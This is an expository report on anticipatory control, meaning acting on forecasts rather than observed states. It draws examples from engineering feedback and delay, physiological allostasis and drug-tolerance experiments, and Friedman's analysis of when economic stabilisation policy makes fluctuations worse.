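# Risks of anticipatory control: agents that act on predicted rather than observed states

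## What does it mean to act on a predicted state, and why do it?

Anticipatory control is control in which actions depend on predicted states or disturbances, not only on observed ones. A driver uses it when braking before a bend, and a heating system uses it when it starts up because an outdoor sensor registers falling temperatures, while the rooms are still warm. Engineers, physiologists and decision theorists have all studied it, often under different names, and they usually contrast it with the simpler policy of waiting until something has gone wrong and then correcting it. In this report, an agent is anything that observes and acts, whether a person, an organism, a machine or an institution, and a forecast is an agent's prediction of a future state or disturbance.

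A shower with long pipes illustrates most of the subject. The water feels too cold, so the bather turns up the heat. The warmer water is still in the pipe, so the bather feels no change and turns the heat up again. By the time the first warm water arrives, hotter water from the later turns is already in the pipe. The shower becomes far too hot, the bather keeps turning the heat down for too long, and the cycle repeats.

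This bather relies on feedback, which means acting on the measured difference between the observed state and the target. The delay, or dead time, is the time between an action and its first observable effect. The gain is how large an action the agent takes for an error of a given size. In this example, it is how far the bather turns the tap for each degree the water is too hot or too cold.

A second bather knows the shower, turns the tap once to the setting that worked yesterday, and waits. MathWorks' *Control of Processes with Long Dead Time* points out that someone who has learned the right setting gets the right temperature as soon as the shower reacts. Both bathers feel the same cold water, but the second acts on a forecast of how warm the water in the pipe will be when it arrives.

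The advantage lasts as long as the forecast is right. If the boiler runs hotter today, yesterday's shower setting will scald the bather. This kind of difference between the agent's internal model and the system it controls is called model mismatch. Trouble can also come from a disturbance, which is an outside influence on the controlled state that the agent does not choose. For example, someone may open the kitchen tap and take some of the shower's hot water. A bather who hears the tap and adjusts the shower before its temperature changes is using feedforward, which means acting on a predicted or measured disturbance before it changes the controlled state. The agent's horizon is the number of steps ahead it predicts.

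### One equation for the shower and much else

A single line of arithmetic can carry these ideas:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Time moves in steps, numbered t. The state x(t) is the deviation from the target at step t, u(t) is the action, and w(t) is the disturbance. The growth factor a is the number that the deviation is multiplied by at each step if nobody acts. With a = 0.5, a deviation of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. With a = 1, a deviation stays the same and the effects of disturbances accumulate. With a = 1.2, a deviation of 1 grows past 6 after ten steps. Engineers call this growth instability.

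Feedback in this notation is u(t) = −k·x(t), where k is the gain. Substituting it gives x(t+1) = (a − k)·x(t) + w(t), so the controlled system has growth factor a − k. Any gain that puts a − k between −1 and 1 makes deviations shrink over time, even if a is large.

Delay spoils this. Suppose the agent sees the state τ steps late, so the best it can do with raw feedback is u(t) = −k·x(t−τ). In the shower example, a = 1 and x is the temperature of the water leaving the tap. Each turn of the tap changes that temperature permanently, and the bather feels the change τ steps later. Suppose τ = 2, the water starts 10 degrees too cold, and the bather corrects the full felt error at every step (k = 1). The water leaving the tap is then right after one step, 10 degrees too hot after two and 20 too hot after three. Ignoring the limits of a real tap, it is 40 degrees too cold by the eighth step and 70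 too hot by the twelfth. The second bather makes one turn worth 10 degrees and then waits, and the water on the skin is right three steps later. If the tap is 50% stronger than the bather believes, that turn overshoots by 5 degrees, and the bather can find this out only by feeling the water.

### Three ways to act early

Anticipatory action takes three forms, and they fail in different ways.

An agent can offset a predicted disturbance by subtracting its forecast, ŵ(t), from the feedback it already applies, so that u(t) = −k·x(t) − ŵ(t). If the actual disturbance is w(t), only the forecast error, w(t) − ŵ(t), then disturbs the state. In a water-tank example from MathWorks, most of the temperature fluctuation comes from changes in the inflow, so the controller measures the inflow and adjusts before the tank cools. Measurement alone may not be enough, though. The textbook chapter *Feedforward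 Design* shows that perfect feedforward requires the inverse of the process, and that the inverse of a process with a delay contains a term that depends on future values. An action that takes effect after five minutes can cancel only a disturbance that the agent knew about five minutes in advance.

An agent can also use prediction to compensate for a delay. If its latest reading is x(t−τ), it estimates the current state by multiplying that reading by the factor a once for each step that has passed and adding the effects of the actions it has taken since. It then applies its feedback to that estimate. The second bather does this informally by remembering that the tap has already been turned. The Smith predictor is a standard engineering design for this.

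The last form is moving the target ahead of need. A household that wants warm rooms at seven raises the thermostat at six. It is forecasting its own future need, since at six the temperature is fine and no disturbance is coming. Physiologists call the bodily version allostasis, in which the organism pre-sets its optimum to a predicted level (Deans, 2021, *Biological Prescience*). A wrong forecast is harder to notice in this form because the feedback loop holds the system at the wrong target.

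Many practical controllers combine forecasting with regular observation, and the best-known scheme is model predictive control (MPC). In each round, the agent starts from the latest measurement, uses its model to simulate many possible sequences of actions over the planning horizon, and picks the one with the best predicted result. It carries out only the first step or few steps, then observes the result and plans again. The textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control* describes this as a mixture of feedforward and feedback, because the system runs on its forecast between measurements and each new measurement and recalculation corrects it. If measuring or computing takes a lot of resources, the agent can carry out more steps before it observes again, but it then relies more on the model.

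### Rosen's definition

The standard general definition comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's *Anticipatory Systems* (1985, second edition 2012). It defines an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself, its environment or both, and changes its present state according to the model's predictions about a later time. Science had excluded anticipation because, taken literally, it makes the present depend on the future, which violates causality. Rosen answered this old objection by explaining that the system responds to a model, which is built from past and present information and predicts later states before they occur.

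An organism can act on a predicted state without having a mind. Deans reviews experiments on the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which warms up when an animal swallows it and later runs short of oxygen in the intestine. When experimenters raised the temperature, the bacteria turned down their genes for respiration with oxygen and turned up those for respiration without it, even though oxygen was still plentiful. The "model" is a piece of gene regulation, shaped by selection, in which warmth serves as a sign of coming oxygen loss.

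The definition also does not require the model to be good. Rosen set out to study the behaviour that follows from having any model, "good" or not, so the definition covers the bather with the wrong setting as well as the one with the right setting.

The distinction between anticipatory control and feedback is less sharp than the definition suggests. In the scalar system, the rule u(t) = −a·x(t) is plain feedback with gain a, but it is also exactly what an agent would do if it predicted that the next deviation would be a·x(t) and acted to cancel it. Every forecast is computed from past observations, so one can always rewrite an anticipatory rule as a complicated rule about the past. Using a model does add a particular source of error. If a changes and the agent keeps using the old value, its forecasts will be wrong, and so will the actions based on them.

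### Why not simply wait and see?

Feedback needs little knowledge of the system and corrects errors whatever caused them. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Buffering, feedback, feedforward* adds that most deviations grow gradually, so a sensitive thermostat can detect them when they reach only a tenth of a degree. It also warns that feedforward is bound to make mistakes, such as turning on the heating for a cold evening just as somebody lights the oven, and that these mistakes accumulate until they destroy the system.

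In the scalar equation, whether that warning holds depends on a. With feedforward alone, a forecast that is always off by 0.1 produces a deviation of 10 after a hundred steps if a = 1, and a larger one if a is greater than 1. If a = 0.5, the deviation levels off at 0.2. Accumulation is therefore a danger in systems where deviations do not shrink on their own, and those systems need some feedback as well.

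The first reason to forecast anyway is that delay limits how fast feedback can safely act. Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, models the shower in continuous time, with a delay of d seconds and a gain k, and finds that the product kd determines whether the temperature oscillates and whether it settles. If kd is below 1/e (about 0.37), the temperature settles without oscillating. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), it oscillates but still settles, and above π/2 the oscillations grow. A bather with a ten-second delay must therefore keep k below about 0.16 per second for the temperature to settle, and below about 0.037 per second to avoid any oscillation.

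The step-by-step version leads to the same conclusion. *Faster Consensus via a Sparser Controller* (Ballotta and Gupta, 2023) studies networks of agents that try to agree on a value using late information. Each agent follows the scalar equation with a = 1 and no disturbance. For a single loop, the paper's stability condition reduces to 0 < k < 2·sin(π / (2(2τ+1))).

| Delay τ (steps) | Gain must stay below |
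|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.15 |

The first bather's gain of 1 was well above the bound for a delay of 2. For long delays, the bound approaches π/(2τ), which is Budd's result.

A low gain keeps a feedback controller stable but makes it slow. In MathWorks' model of an industrial process with a dead time of 94 seconds, a cautiously tuned controller needs about 600 seconds to settle after its target changes. Raising the gain speeds up the response, but it also increases the overshoot and soon makes the system unstable.

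When a system is unstable without control, a gain that is too low fails, as does one that is too high. With a one-step delay, the gain has to lie between a − 1 and 1, where a is the system's growth factor per step, so no gain works if a is 2 or more. Balancing a stick on a fingertip is a familiar example, and shorter sticks are harder to balance because they fall faster. In *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2020) calculates that a person with a neural lag of 0.07 seconds can robustly balance only sticks longer than about half a metre, whereas a camera system with a lag of 0.02 seconds could balance a stick of 4 centimetres.

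With a correct model, the agent in the scalar system can predict the present state from the late reading and apply its feedback to the prediction. The growth factor under control is then a − k again, as if there were no delay. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, a theoretical paper on controlling an unstable system through a noisy channel, similarly notes that a fixed delay degrades performance but does not change stability, as long as the delay is known.

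Delay reduces performance even with a perfect model, because the agent cannot predict disturbances that occur after its last reading, and these grow uncorrected until it observes them. With a = 1.5 and a delay of three steps, disturbances no larger than 1 can push the state to about 8, whereas an agent without delay would keep it to at most 1.

Some systems, at the other extreme, settle quickly by themselves. With a = 0.5, a deviation seen ten steps late has already shrunk to about a thousandth of its size, so a correction based on the old measurement would only create a new deviation. *The role of communication delays in the optimal control* (2025) also finds, for a broader class of systems, that the best feedback gain falls as the delay grows, and that late measurements are useless for control when the system's own changes are much faster than the delay. An agent controlling such a system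 can either act on a forecast of the next disturbance or leave the system alone.

The second reason to forecast is that some deviations cannot be undone, and feedback can respond to a deviation only after it appears. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a person who sees a gun pointed at them and does better to move at once than to wait until they feel the bullet. *E. coli* faces a similar risk, since switching between kinds of respiration takes time and a badly timed switch can kill the cell.

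Both reasons lead the agent to rely on its forecast when it is least able to check it. With a long delay, the model must predict more steps before the next reading, and an irreversible harm leaves no second attempt. This raises two questions. The first is how prediction errors compound when each predicted state becomes the starting point for the next prediction and the agent acts on the result. The second is when an agent should wait for confirmation, meaning further evidence on whether a predicted event is real, and when waiting is riskier than preemption, meaning intervening to prevent the event before anyone has observed it.

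## How does the body regulate itself by prediction, and how does that fail?

The two reasons for acting on a forecast, slow feedback and irreversible harm, both apply to animals. Hormones take time to reach their targets and cells take time to build new proteins, but an animal loses consciousness within seconds if blood stops reaching its brain. Physiologists have argued for decades about how much of the body's regulation is anticipatory, and they have run some of the clearest experiments on what happens when the anticipation is wrong.

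The classical account is homeostasis, which the American physiologist Walter Cannon defined in 1929 as the way the body keeps quantities such as temperature, blood sugar and blood pressure within safe limits. Textbooks came to teach it as feedback around a set point, or target value. In *Allostasis*, Sterling and Eyer (1988) proposed a different principle, which they named allostasis, meaning "stability through change". Sterling explains in the opening chapter of *Allostasis, Homeostasis, and the Costs of Physiological Adaptation* (ed. Schulkin, 2004) that the word was meant to stress that bodily quantities vary and that the variation anticipates demand. On this view the brain predicts what the body will need, adjusts many quantities at once to meet that need, and overrides the local feedback that would resist the change.

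### Why prepare instead of correcting?

Sterling argued this most strongly in a later review, *Allostasis* (2012), which calls error correction by feedback "inherently inefficient". Sterling argues that feedback exists throughout the body but could not be the main way the body regulates itself. An organism that anticipates its needs makes fewer and smaller errors and can use remembered errors to avoid new ones. It can also match the capacities of its organs to one another and share resources among them instead of keeping a reserve in each.

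Resting muscle uses about 1.2 litres of blood a minute, and muscle at peak effort uses about 22, according to Sterling's chapter in the Schulkin volume. The heart pumps more during effort, but not enough to meet this demand, so the body diverts about a tenth of the muscles' peak supply from other organs. The kidneys' and the gut's shares of the heart's output each fall from about 20% to 1%. The body cannot store much oxygen, and an animal that kept spare capacity for every organ would need a larger heart, lungs and gut. So the brain has to set priorities. If someone has just eaten and must suddenly run in the heat, muscle, gut and skin all need the same blood, and the brain may resolve the conflict by triggering vomiting.

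This shows that organs need a coordinator, but not that the coordinator has to predict, because the brain could in principle wait until a muscle's oxygen began to fall and then send it more blood. Prediction avoids that shortfall, but the body sometimes prepares for efforts that never come. Budaev, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *When prediction fails*, a review of stress in animals, add that preparation uses energy whether or not the forecast is right. They also describe an experiment in which a forecast helped. European sea bass that saw a cue one minute before a stressor reacted less strongly and released less of the stress hormone cortisol.

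The sight, smell and taste of food trigger a release of insulin before any of the meal's sugar reaches the blood. The insulin prompts muscle and fat to take up sugar and the liver to stop releasing it. The pulse is small, but Ramsay and Woods (2016), in *Physiological Regulation*, report that it greatly limits the rise in blood sugar, and that a person or animal that fails to produce it shows symptoms of diabetes for that meal. Animals can learn to release insulin in response to an odour within two trials, whereas Pavlov's dogs often needed more than a hundred to learn to salivate at a sound. Once an animal has learned its mealtime, the time of day alone triggers insulin, even if no food arrives. This release is hard to explain as the correction of an existing error, because the time of day is not a measurement of blood sugar.

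The evidence from blood pressure is less direct. Sterling's main evidence is a 24-hour record from one healthy adult. For two hours the pressure fluctuated around 110/70. It fell to 80/50 while the subject dozed in a lecture, jumped to 150/70 when someone jabbed the subject with a pin, reached 170/90 during sex and sank as low as 55/30 in sleep. Sterling takes this as a sign that the brain matches pressure to anticipated demand. The record does count against a fixed set point, but it is weak evidence of prediction, because the jump came after the pin. The rise was anticipatory only in the sense that higher pressure can bring blood to the muscles before they run short of oxygen. Cannon reported a clearer case, in which members of the Harvard football team had so much sugar in their blood that it spilled into their urine while they were still waiting for a game to begin.

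### A model in which the target moves

*Allostatic Self-efficacy* (Stephan, Manjaly and colleagues, 2016), a theoretical paper on fatigue and depression, expresses allostasis in equations. It starts from the idea that the brain holds beliefs about the state of the body as probability distributions. A set point is then the mean, m, of a belief about what value a quantity should have. The precision of that belief, p, is one divided by its variance. Precision is very high for blood oxygen, because only a narrow range of values is compatible with life, and lower for blood pressure.

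In ordinary perception, a sensor reading that conflicts with a belief changes the belief, and changes it more when the sensor is precise and the belief is imprecise. Stephan and colleagues model the belief about the set point as fixed, so the brain can reduce the conflict only by changing the body.

They measure the conflict as surprise. If y is the sensed value, surprise is ½·p·(y − m)² plus a term that does not depend on y. The action is whatever reduces surprise fastest. In the simplest case, where the sensor reports the bodily quantity x directly, this gives

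action = −p·(y − m), and the rate of change of x = action / λ

where λ is a time constant, long for hormones and short for the reflexes that act on the heart. This is ordinary feedback, and p/λ is its gain. A body with a more precise target simply corrects errors harder.

Control becomes anticipatory when a forecast can change m or p. Stephan and colleagues simulated an imaginary quantity that starts at a set point of 1 with a precision of 1. A disturbance of size 1.5 pushes it down, and the reflex brings it back. Higher levels of the brain then predict another push in the same direction, and the set point m moves to 2. The body and the senses have not changed, and y is still about 1. But the error y − m has changed from 0 to −1, so the action rises from 0 to +1 and the quantity climbs to 2. If the push then arrives all at once, the quantity falls from 2 to 0.5. Without preparation, it would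 have fallen from 1 to −0.5.

Later in the simulation, the brain predicts a disturbance but not its direction. Moving the set point could make things worse, so the brain raises the precision from 1 to 4 instead. This leaves the quantity where it is but makes the correction four times as strong when the disturbance comes. By the equation above, about 37% of a deviation remains after a time λ when the precision is 1, and about 2% when it is 4.

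Both kinds of preparation have drawbacks. With a higher precision, the body also reacts four times as strongly to noise in its own sensors, and the simulated signals become visibly rougher. The equations contain no delay, and a delay would make this worse. In the discrete loop of the shower example, the limit on the gain is 0.62 with a delay of two steps, so a gain of 0.2 is safe, but quadrupling it to 0.8 makes the oscillations grow. If the set point has been moved and the predicted push never comes, the quantity stays at 2 until a new forecast resets it. If the push comes from the other side, the quantity goes to 3.5.

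Stephan and colleagues do not specify the part of the brain's model that makes the forecasts, so they leave open how good the forecasts are. The simulation shows what a body could do with a forecast, but it was not fitted to any measurements.

A control engineer would usually assign one penalty to being away from the safe value and another to acting, then calculate the course of action with the lowest total penalty given the forecast. That calculation would determine how far to move the target and for how long, whereas in the simulation the move from 1 to 2 is an assumption. Stephan and colleagues discuss a related framework, Bayesian decision theory, which they say would need estimates of the present state of the body and the environment, and predictions of how both will develop and how well an action would keep the body near its set point over time. They wrote in 2016 that no model of decision-making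 included all of these.

### Did homeostasis already include anticipation?

Many physiologists thought that Sterling and Eyer had criticized an oversimplified version of homeostasis. In *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*, Ramsay and Woods (2014) point out that Cannon chose the prefix "homeo-", meaning similar, over "homo-", meaning the same, to allow for variation. Other researchers had included an adjustable set point in models of body temperature more than twenty years before the term "allostasis" existed. Cannon never discussed learned anticipation as part of homeostasis, but he knew of Pavlov's work on digestive secretions that begin before food arrives. Ramsay and Woods agree with the physiologist Carpenter, who complained that teachers had presented negative feedback as if it were the only kind of biological control, and that this "folk-belief"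 had spread to universities. They see a learned anticipatory response as the same corrective response made earlier, and think the concept of homeostasis can easily include it.

In *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, Bechtel and Bich (2024) trace the narrow version of homeostasis to the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his fellow cyberneticists of the 1940s, who modelled all purposeful behaviour as feedback towards a set point. They also note that the biologist Moore-Ede distinguished "reactive" from "predictive" homeostasis in 1986, two years before Sterling and Eyer's paper. However, some researchers still use the word homeostasis only for reactions to a deviation that has already occurred. Sterling wants to replace homeostasis rather than extend it, because doctors who think in terms of set points treat any unusual value as a fault to repair.

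The defenders of homeostasis have the better case on the history, and much of the dispute is about terminology. Insulin arrives before the sugar under either framework. But the choice of framework affects how people interpret data. Blood sugar often dips shortly before a meal. Researchers who expected feedback took the dip as the deficit that makes an animal eat. Ramsay and Woods suggest that it may instead be part of the body's preparation for the meal, caused by insulin released in anticipation.

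Research on body temperature raises a harder problem for models like the one by Stephan and colleagues. It has found no central set point that the brain compares with a reading. Several separate loops seem to control temperature, each with its own sensors and threshold, and body temperature settles where their effects balance. If so, a "shifted target" is a convenient description of several loops changing at once. The equations could still predict what the body does, but we shouldn't expect the brain to store the target m as a single value.

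The perceptual control theory of William Powers suggests another objection, that apparent prediction can be feedback on a quantity the observer has overlooked. As Stephan and colleagues summarise it, Powers held that organisms act to keep what they sense close to an internal reference, and that higher levels of control work by changing the references of lower ones. When an animal walks into the cold, its skin cools first, and sensors in the skin make blood vessels narrow and heat production rise before the core cools. This looks like prediction to someone who records only core temperature, but it is feedback on skin temperature. Ramsay and Woods use the same example for strategies that only "appear to be anticipatory". The response is still feedforward relative to the core, but it needs no forecast because the animal has already measured the disturbance.

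Regulation can be labelled anticipatory even when it involves no prediction. Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, gave groups of six artificial animals either a fixed energy set point or one that moved with a hormone-like signal, and the animals with the movable set point stayed viable for longer. The signal rises with the animals' present errors and falls with the food and company they can see at that moment. No part of the rule predicts a later state, although Khan describes the regulation as anticipatory. The animals benefited from adjusting their target to present conditions.

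The objection is strong against the blood pressure record but weak against insulin that appears at mealtime without a meal, because nothing in the animal's present state or surroundings need have changed except the time. One could still describe the time as another input to a feedback loop, since any anticipatory rule can be rewritten as a rule about the past. We can find out whether an animal depends on a forecast by separating the cue from the event.

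### What happens when the cue and the event come apart?

Experimenters have done this with food and with drugs, and Ramsay and Woods point out that the results match.

| | Meal | Drug, after repeated use |
|---|---|---|
| Cue and event together | Limited rise in blood sugar | Tolerance |
| Event without the cue | High blood sugar | Drug effect unopposed, possibly fatal |
| Cue without the event | Low blood sugar | Symptoms like those of withdrawal |

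The example in the drug column depends on a learned compensating response. Heroin slows breathing, and the body detects this and counteracts it. After many injections in the same surroundings, the surroundings alone trigger the response, so it has already begun when the drug arrives. The same dose then has less effect, which is part of what doctors call tolerance. In the notation used for the shower, the body subtracts a forecast ŵ from a disturbance w. If the usual cues are missing, the learned part of ŵ is close to zero while w is unchanged.

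Siegel, Hinson and colleagues (1982), in *Heroin "Overdose" Death*, tested whether this could decide between life and death. They gave rats 15 intravenous injections of heroin, one every other day, raising the dose from 1 to 8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. On the days between, each rat had an injection of sugar solution in a different place. The two places were the room where the rats lived and a separate room with constant white noise. Some rats always had heroin at home and sugar solution in the noisy room, and for others it was the reverse. A control group had only sugar solution, in both places. Then every rat received 15 milligrams per kilogram, a much larger dose than any before. The results appear in FromThePage's *Pages That Need Review*, a transcription of the original paper:

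| Group | Rats | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier heroin, final dose in the heroin place | 37 | 32.4% |
| Earlier heroin, final dose in the other place | 42 | 64.3% |
| No earlier heroin | 28 | 96.4% |

Among rats with the same history of heroin, changing the place where they got the last dose doubled the death rate. Experience with the drug lowered mortality by 64 percentage points in rats that got the last dose where they expected it, but by only half as much in rats that got it elsewhere. Because experience still gave some protection in the other place, not all tolerance depends on these cues. The pattern held in all six repetitions of the experiment.

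Both places were familiar to the rats, although people often describe this as an experiment about unfamiliar surroundings. The rats had received injections in both, and it made no significant difference which one was the heroin place, so the stress of a strange room is unlikely to have killed them. The second place differed because the rats had never been given heroin there before, and it may even have become a sign that no heroin was coming.

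Siegel and colleagues measured the deaths in this experiment but inferred the compensating response. They did not record breathing or any other sign of that response before the final dose. They inferred it from other studies, in which animals that received a harmless injection in the usual drug surroundings often showed the opposite of the drug's effects. The inference is a good one, and experiments with other drugs support it. *The heroin overdose mystery* (Siegel, 2016) reports that rats or mice died more often in the changed surroundings in every such experiment, whether the drug was heroin, alcohol or the sedative pentobarbital.

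The evidence in humans is weaker. Siegel describes a man in Budapest who had used heroin for about four years, usually at home with his wife. One day he injected alone in a public toilet, where he had never injected before, and died after taking about the same amount as the day before. Others who bought from the same dealer that day came to no harm. Researchers also interviewed overdose survivors in Newark and Barcelona, and found that most of the overdoses had happened in new settings. These reports depend on the memories of survivors and friends, and we can't tell how much a new setting adds to the risk without knowing how often people inject in new settings without harm. Siegel says that measuring the added risk would require randomly assigning people to a dangerous condition.

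### Cooling that turned into overheating

The body is exposed to disturbances it fails to predict. It can also overcorrect for those it does predict, and the evidence for this comes mainly from research on body temperature and pain.

Rats become colder when they first breathe the anaesthetic nitrous oxide (laughing gas). Ramsay and Woods summarise experiments from Ramsay's laboratory in which this cooling shrank over repeated sessions, until eventually the rats became hotter than normal while breathing the gas. They call this a sign reversal. A different group found the same with nicotine, where the overheating was clear by the fifth dose.

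If a rat overheats after the drug has worn off, or because it met the cues and no drug followed, then the learned response was the right size but had no drug effect to oppose. Anyone who accepts learned anticipation would expect this. Overheating while the drug is still present is more surprising, because the body's response must be larger than the drug effect it opposes. Ramsay and Woods had once believed that tolerance could shrink a drug's effect to zero but not reverse it.

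Pain research gives the strongest evidence that such reversals occur. Experimenters fitted rats with small pumps that released the painkiller fentanyl at a constant rate. The rats first became less sensitive to pain, then more sensitive than untreated rats. Because the supply of the drug never fell, withdrawal cannot explain the increased sensitivity.

Ramsay and Woods favour an explanation of this overshoot that involves no forecasting error, in which separate control loops push body temperature in opposite directions and the heating loops have the stronger effect. A forecast that overestimated the disturbance would also produce an overshoot. If a gas lowers body temperature by 1 degree and the prepared response raises it by 1.3, the animal ends up 0.3 degrees too warm. But animals that forecast well should learn from the excess and prepare less next time, and these prepared more. Ramsay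 and Woods compare the overshoot to that of armadillos, which responded to air at −5 °C by shivering until their body temperature was up to 3 degrees higher than in comfortable surroundings. In a later experiment, the excess heat lasted through three hours of cold. Learning could make such a response faster, but Ramsay and Woods doubt that it could account for one so large and persistent.

The reversal has been measured, but its cause is still unsettled. It also differs from overcontrol in the strict sense, in which a quantity varies more because the controller acts too much, since here the quantity can be steady at the wrong level.

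### Allostatic load and high blood pressure

Preparation can do harm over years even if each response is appropriate. In *Stress and the individual. Mechanisms leading to disease* (1993), McEwen and Stellar called this harm allostatic load. They defined it as the harm from long exposure to fluctuating or heightened nerve and hormone responses, when a person faces repeated or chronic challenges that they find especially stressful. Cortisol and adrenaline help in an emergency but contribute to disease if the emergencies never stop. McEwen's later review, *Allostasis and allostatic load*, links the load to childhood abuse and neglect and reports that measures of it follow a gradient across the whole range of income and social status.

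Load can build up even when the body predicts correctly, so a high load does not show that a prediction was wrong. A nurse on permanent night shifts, for example, may predict each night's demands correctly and still accumulate load from meeting them. Budaev and colleagues list wrong prediction as only one of the conditions under which load becomes harmful, along with challenges that exceed what the organism can manage and challenges that go on too long.

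In a chapter for the Schulkin volume, Sterling objects that even supporters had come to equate allostasis with stress or the fight-or-flight response. If that were all it meant, Sterling writes, critics would be right to dismiss it as a fancy word for an old idea. Sterling and Eyer had used the term for the efficient everyday regulation of a healthy body, including the fall in blood pressure during a dull lecture. The emphasis on allostatic load changed the term's meaning so much that, by 2016, Ramsay and Woods described a commonly accepted view that homeostasis is regulation that works and allostasis is regulation that has gone wrong. Other physiologists had asked whether the new term was needed, since every form of regulation puts some burden on the body.

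Sterling's own account of disease concerns essential hypertension, high blood pressure with no obvious defect behind it. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when he was canvassing door to door in poor Black neighbourhoods of Cleveland and noticed how many people were partly paralysed by strokes. Eyer later assembled data showing that stroke, heart disease and hypertension accompany migration, unemployment, segregation and divorce. Sterling concluded that the brain of a person in such conditions keeps anticipating a need for higher pressure, so it makes the kidneys retain salt and water, tightens the blood vessels and increases the appetite for salt. His *Predictive regulation and human design* (2018) repeats this account and adds unlimited access to rich food as a cause.

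If this is right, the raised pressure is an adaptation to expected demand, and if a drug acts on only one of these mechanisms, the others will counteract it. Sterling would rather reduce the demand and give people more control over their lives, so that the brain lowers its prediction. One case in the chapter resembles a test of this approach, though it concerns diabetes. A child had needed emergency hospital treatment 23 times in two years. Therapists helped the parents disagree openly instead of through the child, and the relapses stopped. The result is striking, but it comes from one family, with no comparison group.

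Researchers have measured statistical links between social disruption and hypertension, and they have produced lasting rises in blood pressure in monkeys by prolonging demands on their attention. Sterling interprets the rise as the effect of a forecast. Ramsay and Woods describe the alternatives. Stress might force the pressure up while the body resists, the body might be defending a higher level, or the pressure might have settled at a new balance among several loops. Researchers can distinguish the first two by checking whether the body's other responses oppose or support the higher pressure.

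Even if the body were defending the higher pressure, that would not prove that it was acting on a prediction. Someone who is poor, insecure and often threatened faces more demands every day, and their blood pressure may simply be responding to those demands. A treatment that changed what people expected, but not their circumstances, would help distinguish the two explanations. A fall in their blood pressure would considerably strengthen Sterling's explanation. If it fell only when their circumstances improved, a response to present demand would explain the result equally well.

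## When is acting on a forecast worse than doing nothing?

Overcontrol, in which too much action makes a quantity vary more, can happen even if the agent's forecasts are right more often than wrong. The economist Milton Friedman worked out the condition for this in a 1953 essay, *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability* (reprinted 1966), about whether a government that tries to smooth out booms and slumps will make them worse.

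### Friedman's condition

Let X be the amount by which national income would miss its target if the government did nothing, and U the amount that the government's action adds. Suppose both average zero over time. Income then misses its target by X + U, and the variance of that sum is

Var(X + U) = σx² + σu² + 2ρσxσu

where σx and σu are the standard deviations of the disturbance and of the action's effect, and ρ is the correlation between them. A correlation of −1 means that the action always opposes the disturbance in exact proportion, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. Doing nothing leaves a variance of σx², so the action helps only if the other two terms add up to less than zero, which requires

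ρ < −σu / (2σx)

If the action is as large as the disturbance, σu equals σx, and the correlation must be more negative than −0.5 for the action to help. For normally distributed quantities, a correlation of −0.5 means the action pushes in the right direction two times out of three, so a government that acted on this scale with that success rate would gain nothing.

A smaller action needs less accuracy. The variance is lowest where its derivative with respect to σu, 2σu + 2ρσx, equals zero. For a negative ρ the best size is therefore |ρ|σx, which leaves a variance of σx²(1 − ρ²). With σx = 1:

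| Correlation | No action | Action as large as the disturbance | Best-sized action |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.84 |
| −0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

With the weaker correlation, acting on the same information can help or harm, depending on the size of the government's action. The benefit disappears at twice the best size, so at −0.4 any action larger than 0.8 does harm. Even the best size, which lowers the variance to 0.84, shrinks the typical deviation by only 8%.

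The correlation depends on timing as much as on insight. Bordo and Schwartz (1983), in *The Importance of Stable Money*, explain Friedman's argument that the action has to match the disturbance in both timing and size. Friedman listed three lags that spoil the timing: between the need for action and its recognition, between recognition and action, and between action and effect. Suppose income follows a regular five-year cycle and the government's action is the right size but takes effect late. A ten-month delay, a sixth of the cycle, brings the correlation to −0.5 and cancels the whole benefit. At fifteen months the correlation is zero, so no size of action helps, and with somewhat longer delays the action adds to the boom or slump it was meant to oppose. Forecasting can remove the delay, but forecast errors also weaken the correlation.

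### Does a poor forecast justify a smaller action?

Okun (1972) defended active policy in *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. He argued that if the harm from missing the target grows with the square of the miss, and the forecast is unbiased, the government should act as though the forecast were certain. Greater uncertainty makes success less likely, but it also makes a very large miss more likely if the government does nothing.

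The two results agree if the forecast is calibrated, meaning that whenever it predicts a deviation of 1, the actual deviations average 1. A calibrated forecast varies less than the thing it predicts. If its correlation with the disturbance is 0.4, its standard deviation is only 0.4σx, so the best-sized action is to act on it in full. Acting in full is dangerous when a forecast varies as much as the economy but is only weakly correlated with it. Okun's definition of unbiased, that the errors average zero in the long run, doesn't rule out such forecasts, because exaggerated booms and exaggerated slumps can cancel. Okun pointed out a similar weakness, that someone who always predicted no deviation could also be unbiased in this sense.

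Okun did accept one reason for restraint, which he credited to the economist William Brainard. The government may not know how strongly its own action works. Call the predicted deviation D, the action P and the average effect of one unit of action k, and let the standard deviation of that effect be V times k. The expected squared deviation then contains

(D + kP)² + V²k²P²

plus a term that the action can't change. The second part grows with the action, so closing the whole gap costs more in added uncertainty than it gains. The best action closes a fraction 1/(1 + V²) of the gap. If the uncertainty is half the size of the effect, V is 0.5 and the government should close four-fifths of it. This assumes that uncertainty about the effect is independent of uncertainty about the economy, and that the government starts from the setting whose effects it knows best. Okun concluded that the step towards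 inaction is "generally a small one", and for plausible values of V he was right. Even when V is 1, it pays to close half the gap.

Friedman drew a much stronger conclusion, that the central bank should let the money supply grow at a fixed rate whatever the economy was doing. Bordo and Schwartz, who favoured such a rule, reported mixed evidence for it. Friedman found that it would have outperformed actual American policy between the world wars. In most simulations of the period from 1945 to the mid-1960s, actual policy did better than the rule, but the rule did better in a simulation covering nine industrial countries from the late 1960s to the late 1970s. Levis Kochin applied Friedman's procedure in 1980 and found American monetary policy destabilising over much of the postwar period. The formula gives the threshold, but judging whether a real government met it requires a model to estimate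 what would have happened without its actions.

### Deming's funnel

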